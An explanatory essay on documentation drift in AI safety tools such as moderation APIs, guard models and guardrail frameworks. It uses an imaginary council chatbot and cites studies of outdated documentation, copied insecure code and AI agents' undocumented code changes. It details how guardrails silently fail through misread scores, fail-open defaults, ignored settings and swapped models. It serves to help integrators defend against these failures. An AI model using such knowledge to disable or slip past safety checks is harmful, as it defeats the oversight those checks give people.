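# Documentation drift in AI safety tools and how it leads to misconfigured protections

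## What AI safety tools do and what their documentation must tell an integrator

AI safety tools are software that checks, restricts or tests an AI model from outside it. The most familiar kind is the guardrail, which examines a model's inputs or outputs and can block, change or report them. Evaluation tools run sets of tests on a model or a guardrail and compute a result. Integrators, the developers who build these tools into an application, seldom wrote them, so they depend on documentation to learn what each setting does and what each number means. Software often changes without a matching change to its documentation, and an integrator can then follow the instructions exactly and still end up with a protection that is weak or turned off.

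### One message through a chatbot

Suppose the council of an imaginary town, Eastmere, runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions about benefits, parking permits and refuse collection. Two developers built it around a commercial language model. One guardrail checks each resident's message before the model receives it, and another checks each reply before the resident reads it.

This two-layer arrangement is common. The British government's GOV.UK Chat, for example, has one guardrail that blocks inappropriate questions and another that validates the system's responses, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). *GOV.UK Chat*, the system's transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes how the checks work. Pattern matching rejects any question that contains a phone number, an email address or a card number,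 and a further pass through a language model checks each reply's language, tone and any advice it gives.

A resident of Eastmere now types a harmless message about violence: "My landlord says he'll break my door down if I don't pay by Friday. Can the council help?"

The application sends the text to a detector, the part of the guardrail that judges content. The developers need to know what the detector can examine. If they use OpenAI's hosted service, they can learn from its guide, *Moderation*, that it accepts text and images but not audio, and that seven of its thirteen harm categories, including harassment, work on text only. An image sent without text gets a score of 0 in those seven. If the resident had photographed a threatening letter instead of describing it, the 0 for harassment would have meant "not examined", but a developer who had missed this detail in the guide would have read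 it as "clean". The language of the text also matters. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of moderation for Taiwan, points out that a detector's support for a language does not guarantee reliable results in a regional variety of it.

Integrators also need to know which version of a detector they are using. The name `omni-moderation-latest` refers to whatever model OpenAI currently runs behind it. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading that model and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. The GOV.UK Chat record, by contrast, gives a dated identifier for its language model, so readers can tell exactly which version the team meant.

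A moderation service may return a score, such as 0.62 for violence. OpenAI defines its scores as the model's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the input contains content of that category. *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in specialised fields, lists severity levels from Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and probability scores from the open classifier Detoxify. Integrators need to know which kind of score they are getting, because high confidence that a text mentions violence does not mean the violence is severe. They must also look up what a yes-or-no result means. In the self-check of NeMo Guardrails, a framework documented in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*, the language model outputs "yes" when the application should block the message, but the function that wraps this answer returns True when the application should allow it. A developer who confuses the two will let through messages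 that should be blocked.

The threshold turns the score into a decision. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines a rule for hosted services in which text *y* passes only if *S(y) ≤ τ*, where *S(y)* is the risk score and *τ* the threshold. The resident's message passes with *τ* at 0.7 but not at 0.5. An integrator has to find out whether the tool applies its own threshold, what it is, and whether it differs between categories. OpenAI returns a verdict for each category but not the threshold behind it. In the sample result in its guide, violence is marked as present at a score of 0.860 and graphic violence as absent at 0.377, which is consistent with a threshold of 0.5 but also with many others.

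In many tools, the integrator's own code must then act on the decision. OpenAI's service, for example, does not block anything. When a developer requests moderation scores together with a generated reply, the model generates the reply as usual, and the application has to check the moderation result before showing the text. If the application streams the reply, displaying it as the model writes, the scores arrive only after the full text is ready, by which time the resident may have read most of it. If the moderation step fails, the result can contain an error instead of scores, and the developers must decide whether the chatbot then fails open, letting the content through, or fails closed, blocking it.

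The last step is logging. GOV.UK Chat stores questions, answers and the individual model responses for 12 months. Eastmere's developers need to know what the guardrail records automatically and what their application must record. Most importantly, they need to know whether a log entry shows if the detector passed a message or never examined it. The model's reply then goes through the same steps in the second guardrail, which uses a different detector and where each of these terms may well have a different meaning.

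### Four kinds of tool

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a hosted service. The provider runs the detector, and the integrator sends content and gets results back. This kind of tool takes the least work to install, but the provider can change the detector at any time, so the documentation has to cover changes the integrator didn't ask for.

An open-weight guard model is a language model trained to moderate, whose maker publishes it for others to run. Meta's Llama Guard is a long-standing example, and *TWGuard* lists Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard among the alternatives. These models differ in their harm categories, input and output formats, and intended settings. The weights change only when the integrator replaces them, which removes one source of unexpected changes. But the integrator has to supply the prompt in the right form and convert the model's text output into a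 decision. NVIDIA's catalog includes a parser that treats "yes" as unsafe and "no" as safe, with a warning that a prompt for a different task will need different logic. In the same catalog's fact-checking prompt, for example, "yes" means that the answer is correct.

Guardrail frameworks connect detectors to an application and specify what happens when a detector flags a message. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a separate line of work from detectors, with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails as its example. A developer lists the input and output checks in a configuration file, and each check may call a guard model, a hosted service or the chatbot's own language model with a special prompt. NVIDIA supplies example prompts but advises using them only "as a starting point". If Eastmere runs Llama Guard inside NeMo Guardrails to check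 replies, its developers depend on both makers' documentation being accurate and consistent with each other.

Evaluation harnesses, such as the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework Inspect, run outside the live application and never block anything. To compare guardrails, for example, Kuamr and colleagues generated the model's output for every sample in a test set, passed it through each guardrail, recorded whether it was accepted and how long the check took, and compared the decision with the right answer. A misread setting in a harness still weakens a protection indirectly, because people use the results to choose guardrails and thresholds.

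### What integrators read and what they copy

The facts Eastmere needs are scattered across several kinds of documents. Reference pages list every setting and its permitted values. Quickstarts and tutorials show a newcomer how to get a first working result. Code comments explain particular lines within the code. A model card, the page that accompanies a published model, describes the model's training, intended use and limits, and a guard model's card usually also gives the prompt format. Changelogs and release notes record what changes in each new version. Blog tutorials, forum answers and other third-party material are outside the maker's control.

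In *Understanding Documentation Use Through Log Analysis*, Nam, Macvean and colleagues (2023) sorted the documentation of four Google services into eleven types. A typical product had around 150 pages of guides and around 300 pages of reference material and release notes, so a single changed default may require corrections in several places.

Integrators copy mainly from the examples. Meng, Steinhardt and Schubert (2019) watched 11 developers work with a shipping service they had never used. The tasks involved configuring requests rather than writing programs, much like installing a hosted guardrail. The developers spent about 21 per cent of the session on pages of examples, 18 per cent on the reference and 8 per cent on the page of concepts, which three of them almost entirely ignored. Methodical and impatient developers alike began with sample code and modified it. The impatient ones tended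 to skip the surrounding text and then start each new task from their solution to the previous one, errors included. The sample is too small for the percentages to be reliable, but the habit is well documented. *Novices' Learning Barriers When Using Code Examples in Open-Ended Programming* (2021) summarises earlier research in which programmers copied an example to "get something to work with" and tested it briefly.

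OpenAI's guide contains an example of this kind of omission. It gives the same moderated request in five programming languages. The JavaScript, Python, Go and Java versions stop with an error if the moderation step fails, but the Ruby version prints whatever came back. The advice to check for errors is in the text below the code, so a developer who goes straight to the Ruby version may miss it. Testing with one abusive message would not reveal the missing check, because the check matters only when the service fails.

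Developers now also get sample code from AI assistants. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of almost 900 developers, in which 64 per cent used AI to learn and 36 per cent of early-career developers turned to it first. A majority (58 per cent) used it along with technical documentation. However, an assistant can reproduce an example from an old version of a library with no sign that it is old.

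Integrators usually copy from examples, but the changelog is often the only place where they can see that something has changed. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.22.0 of NeMo Guardrails list a breaking change to how certain requests are buffered. It applies only to installations that set a particular variable or create a particular object directly. To use this entry, an integrator must know which of these the copied example does.

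### Drift, misuse and misconfiguration

Documentation drift is a growing disagreement between what the documentation states and what the software does. The term applies only if the documentation was right before something changed. Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues (2019) use the same criterion in *Software Documentation Issues Unveiled*. They examined 878 bug reports, proposed code changes, mailing-list threads and forum discussions about documentation, and classed a problem as one of "up-to-dateness" only if the information had been correct and complete before a change. Of the 485 items that concerned content, 190 involved up-to-dateness, 268 involved missing information and 72 involved wrong information, with some items counted in more than one category. Under their scheme, a default that nobody documented counts as missing information, not as drift. Because the counts cover only problems that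 people raised, they underrepresent faults that mislead readers without their noticing.

The GOV.UK Chat record is a small, real example of documentation drift. Published in October 2025, it describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, after which access would end. The record still said this in June 2026, but by then the chatbot was available to users of an app with 563,000 registrations, as Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The record was accurate when it was published and now misstates the scale of the service, though it does not misstate any guardrail setting.

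Other cases are harder to classify. OpenAI's guide states that an image sent alone scores 0 in text-only categories, but its sample result for a single film frame has a harassment score of 0.0012, with an empty list of the input types to which that score applies. The sample may predate the rule, or the rule may always have been loosely worded; the page alone doesn't show which. The difference is tiny, but code that checks for an exact 0 to detect unexamined categories would fail on the guide's own example. It is safer to test the list of input types.

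Comparing documentation with the previous version of the software catches drift but misses statements that were already false when written. New documentation can have both faults. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write user documentation, found that 36.6 per cent of 1,267 submissions misstated an interface or a behaviour, including defaults, and that 13.3 per cent updated one place but left a related one out of date. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) found drift even in the most popular projects on GitHub, 28.9 per cent of which had at least one outdated reference to code.

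Drift is a condition of the documentation, whereas API misuse and misconfiguration are things integrators do. An API is the interface through which one program calls another. Integrators misuse it when they call it, or interpret its results, in a way that breaks the conditions under which it works. Eastmere's developers would misuse OpenAI's service if they took the 0 for a photographed letter as a clean result. Integrators misconfigure a tool when they choose settings that the software accepts but that leave the system less protected than they intended, such as a threshold of 0.95 left over from a demonstration. Either mistake can happen when the documentation is accurate but nobody has read it, so a misconfigured guardrail does not by itself prove that the documentation was at fault.

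### Errors that people notice and errors that they do not

Kuamr and colleagues define a guardrail's false positive rate as the probability that it rejects content given that the content is safe, and its false negative rate as the probability that it accepts content given that the content is harmful. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other. At a threshold of 0.5, Eastmere's guardrail would have turned away a tenant who had just been threatened.

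That tenant may well telephone the council, but someone who gets improper help from the chatbot has no reason to. Suppose Eastmere receives 10,000 messages a week, of which 50 are harmful, and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones and misses 40 per cent of the harmful ones. That miss rate is plausible, since Kuamr and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Kolla and colleagues in which language-model moderators caught as few as 43.1 per cent of violations. The guardrail then blocks about 130 messages, 100 of them harmless. A developer who reads the blocked messages will correctly conclude that most were blocked by mistake, and will be tempted to raise the threshold. The 20 missed messages are among the 9,870 or so that passed, roughly one in 490, and nobody reads those. The feedback developers get therefore pushes them towards a looser filter, whether or not the town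 needs one.

In a silent failure, the protection does not work, but the application runs normally and no error appears. This happens in NeMo Guardrails when a developer adds the fact-checking rail and its prompt but never sets the variable `$check_facts` to True before a reply. The configuration loads and the chatbot answers, but the check does not run. Forgetting the prompt, by contrast, raises an exception when the configuration loads. NVIDIA documents the variable and explains that it reserves checking for the answers that need it, but only after a configuration example that looks complete without the variable.

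Complaints would not reveal this failure either, because an input guardrail that stops working altogether also stops blocking harmless messages. Eastmere's help desk would receive fewer complaints, which would look like an improvement.

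## How documentation falls behind the software

Documentation can go out of date without anyone noticing, just as a guardrail can stop working unnoticed. When a developer changes code, a compiler checks that the parts still fit together, and automated tests check that they still behave as intended. Many projects run these checks on every change, so a programmer who breaks something usually finds out within minutes. Documentation has no comparable checks. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) attribute drift to this difference, noting that developers update documentation by hand, when the occasion arises, and often incompletely.

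Some automatic checks for documentation exist, but they are shallow. Javadoc and Doxygen, which build reference pages from comments in the code, can report that a parameter has no description, but not whether an existing description is true. *DocSync* (Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of a function whose retry delay changes from seconds to milliseconds while its comment still says seconds. The check passes, and a developer who enters 30, expecting a 30-second delay, gets 0.03 seconds. Sample code can also be hard to test because, as Aghajani and colleagues point out, documentation often shows fragments that cannot run on their own.

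Repairing a page also takes knowledge that few people have. Uddin and Robillard (2015) conclude in *How API Documentation Fails* that completing, clarifying and correcting documentation requires a deep understanding of the implementation. The people with that understanding are usually busy working on the software itself. They must also work out which pages a change affects, and a typical product in the study by Nam and colleagues had about 450 pages.

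User complaints are the remaining way to find gaps in the documentation. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a case from the support queue of a large A/B testing service at Amazon. A user asked why a long analysis job had disappeared, and an AI support agent suggested plausible causes based on the documentation. A human engineer then identified the real cause, which was a machine reset followed by an undocumented time limit. The gap was found because the user asked. Masoero considers the hardest case to be a code change that alters behaviour without any user asking about it. This case is probably common with guardrails, since users don't complain about messages that a guardrail fails to catch.

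### Renamed settings, changed behaviour and broken tutorials

The simplest kind of drift occurs when developers rename something in the software but leave the old name in the documentation. On 1 June 2018 a developer of glog, a logging library from Google, renamed the build setting `DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE` to `DGLOG_GFLAGS_NAMESPACE`. A page of installation instructions kept the old name until Tan, Wagner and Treude reported it, as they describe in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*. The maintainer then deleted the page.

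An old name does little harm if the software rejects it. A call to a function that no longer exists fails with an error, though in Python only when that line runs. Configuration files are riskier, because some programs ignore entries they do not recognise. Suppose Eastmere's file sets `block_threshold` to 0.5, as the guide instructs, but a new version of the guardrail reads `threshold` instead. If the guardrail ignores the old entry, it uses its default value, and the chatbot starts as usual.

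Drift is harder to notice when the behaviour changes but the name stays the same. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy mention a permitted range that shrinks, and a function that once only looked up a user but now also opens a session. An engineer in Uddin and Robillard's survey had encountered a borderline case in HBase, a database system, where the method `getServers()` returned a collection of servers in version 0.90 and a whole number in version 0.92. The case is borderline because the type of the result changed, so a Java compiler would reject most code written for the old version. The compiler would not detect the change if a detector switched from returning a severity between 0 and 1 to returning a probability between 0 and 1.

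Tutorials also go out of date because each one joins several components into a working example, and a change to any component can break it. In Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy's example, a developer converts a database driver from synchronous to asynchronous operation, so calling code no longer simply waits for each answer. This breaks snippets in a general guide elsewhere in the project. The developer was editing a low-level component and had no particular reason to open that guide.

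### A model replaced behind the same address

In all these cases, integrators can, at least in principle, inspect the code that changed. But the provider of a hosted detector can change its behaviour by replacing the model while the address, request format and response format stay the same. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020) cites evidence that prominent cloud vendors did not give the address a new version number when they changed the model. Integrators then had no version number to compare with the documentation.

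For *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues sent the same photographs to image-recognition services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft about every eight days for 11 months, using up to 5,000 images. The responses changed over time, and the vendors did not clearly communicate this risk to developers. Two of the services changed the capitalisation of their labels, which can break a program that looks for an exact word.

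A service's accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its predictions change. *HAPI* (2022), a study that tracked commercial machine-learning services from 2020 to 2022, found that Amazon's sentiment analysis had changed about 10 per cent of its predictions on a set of film reviews, while its accuracy moved by only about 1 per cent, because the service had corrected some errors and introduced others. If Amazon's documentation had quoted the accuracy, that figure would have needed almost no correction and would not have shown users how much the predictions had changed.

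*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) is the study closest to guardrails. It tested how well five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family detected toxic text, using four prompts and two datasets, and treated every pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8 per cent of the combinations of prompt, dataset and update. Most of these updates required a developer to choose a new model name, but one happened under the same name when `gpt-3.5-turbo` switched from a March 2023 version to a June one. On a set of 1,000 online comments, that change reduced the accuracy of the simplest prompt from 76.7 to 67.1 per cent but raised the accuracy of a prompt with two worked examples from 73.3 to 77.4 per cent. Advice about which prompt to use could therefore become wrong without anyone editing the advice or the code.

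The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a detector that was wrong 329 times must have flagged at least 288 harmless ones. In the second dataset, of discussions among programmers, about 43 per cent of the discussions were toxic, but they made up 90 per cent of the cases that a model judged correctly before an update and incorrectly after it, so most of the new errors were missed toxic discussions. In 63.8 per cent of all such reversals, the model gave the same answer in each of 20 repeated runs. An integrator who sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not have caught these. The models are several generations old and Ma and colleagues tested few prompts, so the percentages are weak evidence about current detectors, but the mechanism does not depend on the model's age.

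OpenAI's moderation service now offers some protection against this. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* gives a dated model name, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, as well as the moving name `omni-moderation-latest`, so developers can pin a version. But they have to know they have a choice. Mozilla.ai's guardrail framework, any-guardrail, includes a ready-made connection to the service, and its page *OpenAI Moderation* gives the moving name as the default, so a developer who accepts the default may never type a model name.

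Adding a new model also complicates the documentation for the old one. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a new model for an existing service. The model accepted images, covered more kinds of harm and had newly calibrated scores. From then on, a sentence about "the model" could be true of one generation and false of another. A mirrored copy of OpenAI's guide addresses this by noting that one field of the result is "only available on omni models". OpenAI's current guide makes a further exception for a separate classifier of child sexual abuse material. Developers cannot use this classifier to score a reply in the same request that generates the reply, and they must send images to it separately.

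Readers can miss such notes, and some differences are first reported elsewhere. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a contributor observed that the service returned the new category "illicit" only if the request named the new model. Otherwise, OpenAI's Python library supplied an empty value. Python treats an empty value as false in a yes-or-no test, so a program testing for this category would have handled every message as if it were not illicit, although the model had not checked. A developer could have read the new list of categories, kept an older request that named no model, and wrongly concluded that the chatbot now screened for illicit content.

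### How common drift is

Estimates differ widely, mostly because researchers have used different sources. Uddin and Robillard surveyed people who use documentation at work. In their first survey, 69 IBM employees gave examples of good and bad documentation, from which the researchers identified ten kinds of problem. Missing information appeared in 20 of the examples and ambiguity in 16, but obsolete content in only 6 and incorrect content in 4. In a second survey, 254 developers and architects reported how often each problem occurred and how much trouble it caused. Ambiguity, incompleteness and incorrectness ranked as the most serious. Respondents seldom encountered incorrect content, but when they did, they tended to rate it as severe or as a "blocker", meaning that they gave up and chose another API.

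Those ratings come from one company and are more than a decade old. They also cover only trouble that people noticed.

Aghajani and colleagues found a much larger share of outdated material, 39 per cent of the problems with content, in a sample made up largely of bug reports and proposed changes. People who write those often know the software well enough to spot a mismatch, but much of what they reported was minor, such as links to an old version. In only 21 per cent of the outdated items did the documentation conflict with what the system did. That is about 40 of the 485 content problems, or 8 per cent.

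A few of the errors in Aghajani and colleagues' sample were dangerous. According to the documentation for acid-state, a data-storage library, users could safely delete a folder called Archive, but a user warned that doing so could easily cause permanent data loss. The researchers classed this statement as wrong, not outdated. Of the wrong statements they could trace to a type of document, half were in code examples and a fifth were in installation guides, which integrators are most likely to follow exactly.

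*One Documentation Does Not Fit All* (Thirimanne, Lemango and colleagues, 2025) examined 405 Stack Overflow questions about the documentation of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and found that only two (0.5 per cent) arose from a disagreement between the documentation and the code. Two annotators read each thread, including the answers, and decided what had caused the question. They attributed 64.3 per cent of the questions to inadequate examples, typically ones that the developer could not adapt to a different task, and 28.0 per cent to ambiguity.

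On this evidence, someone improving TensorFlow's documentation should start with better examples. But the sample can't show that the documentation's statements about the code are nearly always right, because people go to Stack Overflow when they are stuck. The most frequent subject in the sample was an error message, and a false statement that leaves the program running is unlikely to send anyone there. *Fuzzing Deep-Learning Libraries via Automated Relational API Inference* (2022) looked for errors more directly by comparing the behaviour of functions that ought to match. It found 162 bugs in the code and 14 in the documentation. All 14 were confirmed, although some may have been wrong from the start.

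Tan, Wagner and Treude's tool, DOCER, also detects outdated documentation without relying on complaints. It collects names of functions, settings and files from a project's README and wiki pages, then counts each name's matches in the source code as it was when somebody last updated the page and as it is now. If a name had at least one match then and has none now, DOCER flags it as outdated.

Among the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, 918 had names that the tool could check, and 265 of those (28.9 per cent) had at least one outdated name. Only 3.9 per cent of the individual names were outdated, but they had been wrong for 4.7 years on average. When Tan, Wagner and Treude followed the full history of 800 projects, they found that 82.3 per cent had contained an outdated name at some time. About 55 per cent of the outdated names that maintainers eventually dealt with were still there after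 a month. Only 5.4 per cent of Google's own projects currently have an outdated name, perhaps because most of them are small.

DOCER makes errors in both directions. The researchers reported suspected cases to 15 Google projects. Four accepted the report, four replied that it was a false alarm and seven did not answer. In one of the false alarms, developers had removed a name from the code but kept the function it described. More importantly for safety tools, DOCER cannot detect a setting that keeps its name and changes its meaning. The 28.9 per cent therefore covers only the kind of drift that is easiest to find. (A later version, described in *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (2023), comments on proposed changes automatically.)

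The same problem now affects the files, often called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that many projects include to describe their code to AI coding assistants. Treude and Baltes ran DOCER's method on such files in 356 repositories and found outdated names in 23.0 per cent of them. One of the two checked 50 of the flagged names by hand and judged 32 to be outdated. They treat the percentage as a sign that the check is feasible, not as a precise rate. An assistant that reads one of these files may write code that relies on a function that no longer exists, and the developer who asked for the code may never have opened the file.

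### Code changes written by AI agents

AI agents write a growing share of the code that documentation must describe. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) covers 29,669 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that five coding agents wrote in 2,585 open-source repositories between December 2024 and August 2025. All of them changed at least one code file, but 18,751 (63.2 per cent) changed no documentation file, such as a README, a changelog or a page in the documentation folder.

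The proportion ranged from 48.1 per cent for Claude Code to 72.8 per cent for Devin, and it depended heavily on the task. It was highest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), at 77.5 per cent. That figure is the least worrying, since refactoring often leaves the instructions correct. The 55.2 per cent for new features is harder to excuse, because users usually have to learn something to use a new feature. The researchers counted configuration files as code, so the 63.2 per cent would include a change in which an agent lowered a guardrail's default threshold in such a file and touched no documentation.

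De Michele and Tantithamthavorn call these pull requests "drifted" but stress that the label is a proxy. It means that no documentation file changed, whether or not one needed to. The method therefore counts an internal fix that users will never notice as drift and an unrelated changelog line as an update. It also misses comments inside code files and documentation on separate websites, which inflates the figure. The study has no human baseline because the data on human pull requests did not list the files changed, so people may well do no better. The data end in August 2025, and newer agents have since overtaken the ones studied. OpenAI's Codex made about two-thirds of the pull requests.

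The researchers next used the 19,881 merged pull requests to test whether undocumented changes led to more bug fixes later. Documented pull requests were larger, changing 24.8 files on average against 6.4 for undocumented ones, so there were more files in which a later fix could occur. Without adjusting for size, documented pull requests averaged 3.78 bug fixes to the files they had changed within 30 days, compared with 2.11 for undocumented ones.

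De Michele and Tantithamthavorn first compared pull requests with equal numbers of code files, but those that included documentation still had more fixes. They attribute this to the documentation files, which were still counted and also needed fixes. When they then compared 177,743 changes to individual code files, the result reversed. Within 30 days, 15.3 per cent of the files changed without documentation needed a fix, compared with 14.1 per cent of those changed with it, a relative difference of 8.6 per cent. After 90 days, the figures were 16.6 and 14.9 per cent, a relative difference of 11.7 per cent.

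Documented pull requests had more files that needed a fix within 30 days because they changed more files, even though each file was slightly less likely to need one. The average documented pull request changed 16.3 code files, and at a rate of 14.1 per cent, about 2.3 of them needed a fix. The average undocumented one changed 4.2 code files, and at a rate of 15.3 per cent, about 0.6 needed a fix.

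The difference per file is small, at most 1.7 percentage points, and missing documentation may not be the cause, because the comparison does not control for the type of task. Agents updated documentation in only 23.2 per cent of their bug-fixing pull requests, and a file that has just needed one fix may be prone to needing more. The later fix may also repair a fault that existed long before the change. The finding supports treating an undocumented change as a mild warning sign, but it does not show that writing documentation prevents bugs.

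The result on persistence is stronger. When an agent changed a code file without touching documentation, a later pull request changed both that file and some documentation within 90 days in 24 per cent of cases. When the first change had included documentation, the figure was 48 per cent. Part of this difference reflects the habits of different projects, but comparing files within the same repository still showed an estimated difference of 19 percentage points, with a wide margin of error (3 to 35). The later documentation may concern some other part of the code, so even the 24 per cent overstates how often anyone added the missing documentation.

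Human review does not seem to be catching much of this. More than half of the merged pull requests in each group were accepted within five minutes, mostly automatically, which leaves little time to compare a change with the documentation. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) examined 1,478 agent and 519 human pull requests from the same dataset that were supposed to be about documentation. No documentation file changed in 29.0 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 16.6 per cent of the human ones. The researchers also found 119 files that a person had edited after an agent. In 41 of them, the person deleted nothing, though some of these people may have read the agent's text carefully and found it correct.

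## Outdated examples and the code copied from them

An outdated page does no damage until somebody uses it, and integrators mostly use the sample code. A developer with a deadline changes only the parts that obviously need changing and keeps the rest of the example, including its model name, prompt, settings and omissions.

NVIDIA's catalog, for instance, explains how to add a content safety check to NeMo Guardrails. The sample configuration in the documentation for version 0.20.0 sets the chatbot's main model to `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct`, an OpenAI model from 2023. If OpenAI no longer offers the model when Eastmere's developers copy the file, they will get an error and choose another. If the model still works, they may keep it, and it can then weaken the guardrail as well as the chat. This is because the framework's self-checks can run on the chatbot's main model, and NVIDIA warns that these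 checks depend strongly on how well the model follows instructions.

### Security code copied from Stack Overflow

The best evidence on copied examples comes from an experiment in Android programming, first published in 2016 and described in *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017). The 54 participants, most of them students, had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four programming tasks. Every task had at least one secure and one insecure solution. In one, the app had to connect over HTTPS to a server whose certificate carried the wrong name, and the easy but insecure solution was to accept any certificate. The instructions did not mention security. Some participants could use only the official Android documentation, some only Stack Overflow and some only two books, while the rest could use anything.

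| Source allowed | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51.4%) | 17 |
| Books | 37 | 27 (73.0%) | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (65.5%) | 10 |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (85.7%) | 3 |

The official documentation group and the Stack Overflow group were about the same size and produced the same number of solutions that both worked and were secure. The percentages make the official documentation look much safer because the Stack Overflow group finished more tasks (67 per cent against 40 per cent), and nearly all the extra solutions were insecure. Several people restricted to the official documentation or the books could explain the secure approach but could not turn it into code.

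Participants who were free to choose their sources all opened the official documentation, and all but one also opened Stack Overflow. Their results were closer to those of the Stack Overflow group, perhaps because they often pasted a Stack Overflow snippet as the time limit approached. One participant said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet anyway. Others may have had no warning. Ten of the 20 relevant threads with ready-to-use code contained only insecure code, and only three of those ten discussed the risk.

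*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) compared security-related snippets from Stack Overflow with 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play. It found a match in 15.4 per cent of the apps, and 97.9 per cent of those contained at least one insecure snippet. One insecure snippet, which turns off the check of a server's certificate, appeared in 180,388 apps even though commenters had warned against it. The other insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps.

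Some of the encryption snippets named the cipher, AES, but not its mode of operation, so the software used its default mode, ECB, which is insecure. An app with this fault still encrypts and decrypts correctly, so it will pass an ordinary test.

A match does not prove that a developer copied the code from Stack Overflow. Fischer and colleagues concede that the app and the post could share a third source, though they think this unlikely. Their counts give this possibility some support. Of the 200,672 apps with a match, 198,347 matched a snippet in a question and only 40,786 matched one in an answer. People who ask for help often post code they already have, so some of these snippets may have been circulating before they reached the forum. The study is therefore stronger evidence that insecure code spreads widely than that it spreads from Stack Overflow. The motives for copying are also uncertain.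 In *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums*, Bai, Akgul and Mazurek observed that there were many plausible explanations but little or no empirical evidence.

In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six studies of Stack Overflow code with newer data, and four gave significantly different results. They could not rerun Fischer and colleagues' analysis because some of its tools no longer worked, so they traced 2,370 of the original snippets instead. They found that, by 2023, revisions had made only nine of the insecure snippets secure.

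Jallow and Bugiel got a more encouraging result when they repeated a study of Python code. The share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1 to 4.9 per cent over four years. But the number of snippets open to code injection, which lets an attacker make a program run commands of their choice, rose from 2,319 to 5,734. In C and C++, the share of contributors who had posted code with a weakness rose from 7.5 to 17.0 per cent. So old findings about the forum are a poor guide to its present state, but its users do not reliably fix old answers.

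### Old code from AI assistants

A developer who asks an AI assistant for code may never see the page it came from or its date. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* that models learn from code written for many past versions of a library. They can therefore produce deprecated calls, which still work for now but which the library's developers advise against and may later remove. The output can vary between attempts. When Liu and colleagues had a model complete the same code five times, one completion used the deprecated function `torch.norm`, one used its replacement and three took other approaches.

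The figure researchers usually quote for deprecated API calls in generated code is old. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 37.4 per cent of the API calls GPT-3.5 generated were deprecated, and *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 25 to 38 per cent across eight Python libraries. These rates are a poor guide to how current assistants perform.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, the choice of library version, in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*. They gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to state the version of each library. The chosen versions were typically 9 to 31 months older than the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Depending on the model, 36.7 to 55.7 per cent of the tasks where it gave versions included one with a known security flaw.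 In at least 72 per cent of cases the flaw had been public before the cutoff, so a lack of recent data can't fully explain the models' choices. Old versions are probably more common in their training data.

An old version often installs without an error. If an assistant picks a two-year-old release of a guardrail framework for Eastmere, the installed software may not match the current documentation from the first day, even if NVIDIA or another maker has kept that documentation up to date. In Wang and colleagues' tests, asking the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying version constraints from an outside source substantially reduced both known flaws and compatibility failures.

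Giving an assistant the current documentation also helps, but only partly. Ashik and colleagues tested 11 models on 270 real API changes that were too recent for the models to have learned. When the prompt contained only a description of the change, the models adopted it at least partly in 74.64 per cent of cases, and 42.55 per cent of that code ran. With the full documentation, 66.36 per cent ran. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a benchmark of version-specific tasks, describes a coding assistant that failed even though it could search the web for the right call. The models in Ashik and colleagues' test, such as GPT-4o-mini, are older or smaller than the ones many developers now use, so current rates are probably better. For a guardrail, code that fails to run is also less worrying than code that runs incorrectly, because somebody will notice the failure.

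Assistants also read instructions stored in the project itself. Treude and Baltes found outdated names in the instruction files of 23.0 per cent of repositories, but they flagged only 1.27 per cent of the 18,048 references they could verify. The median affected repository had one outdated reference. An assistant will therefore rarely encounter one, and Treude and Baltes did not measure whether it writes worse code when it does. A single outdated reference can still matter if it concerns a protection. Suppose Eastmere's `AGENTS.md` tells the assistant to pass every reply through `check_reply()`, but a developer has since moved the real check elsewhere and left that function empty. If the assistant follows the instructions, its new code will run normally without checking the replies.

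### A chatbot that blocked its reply to "Hi"

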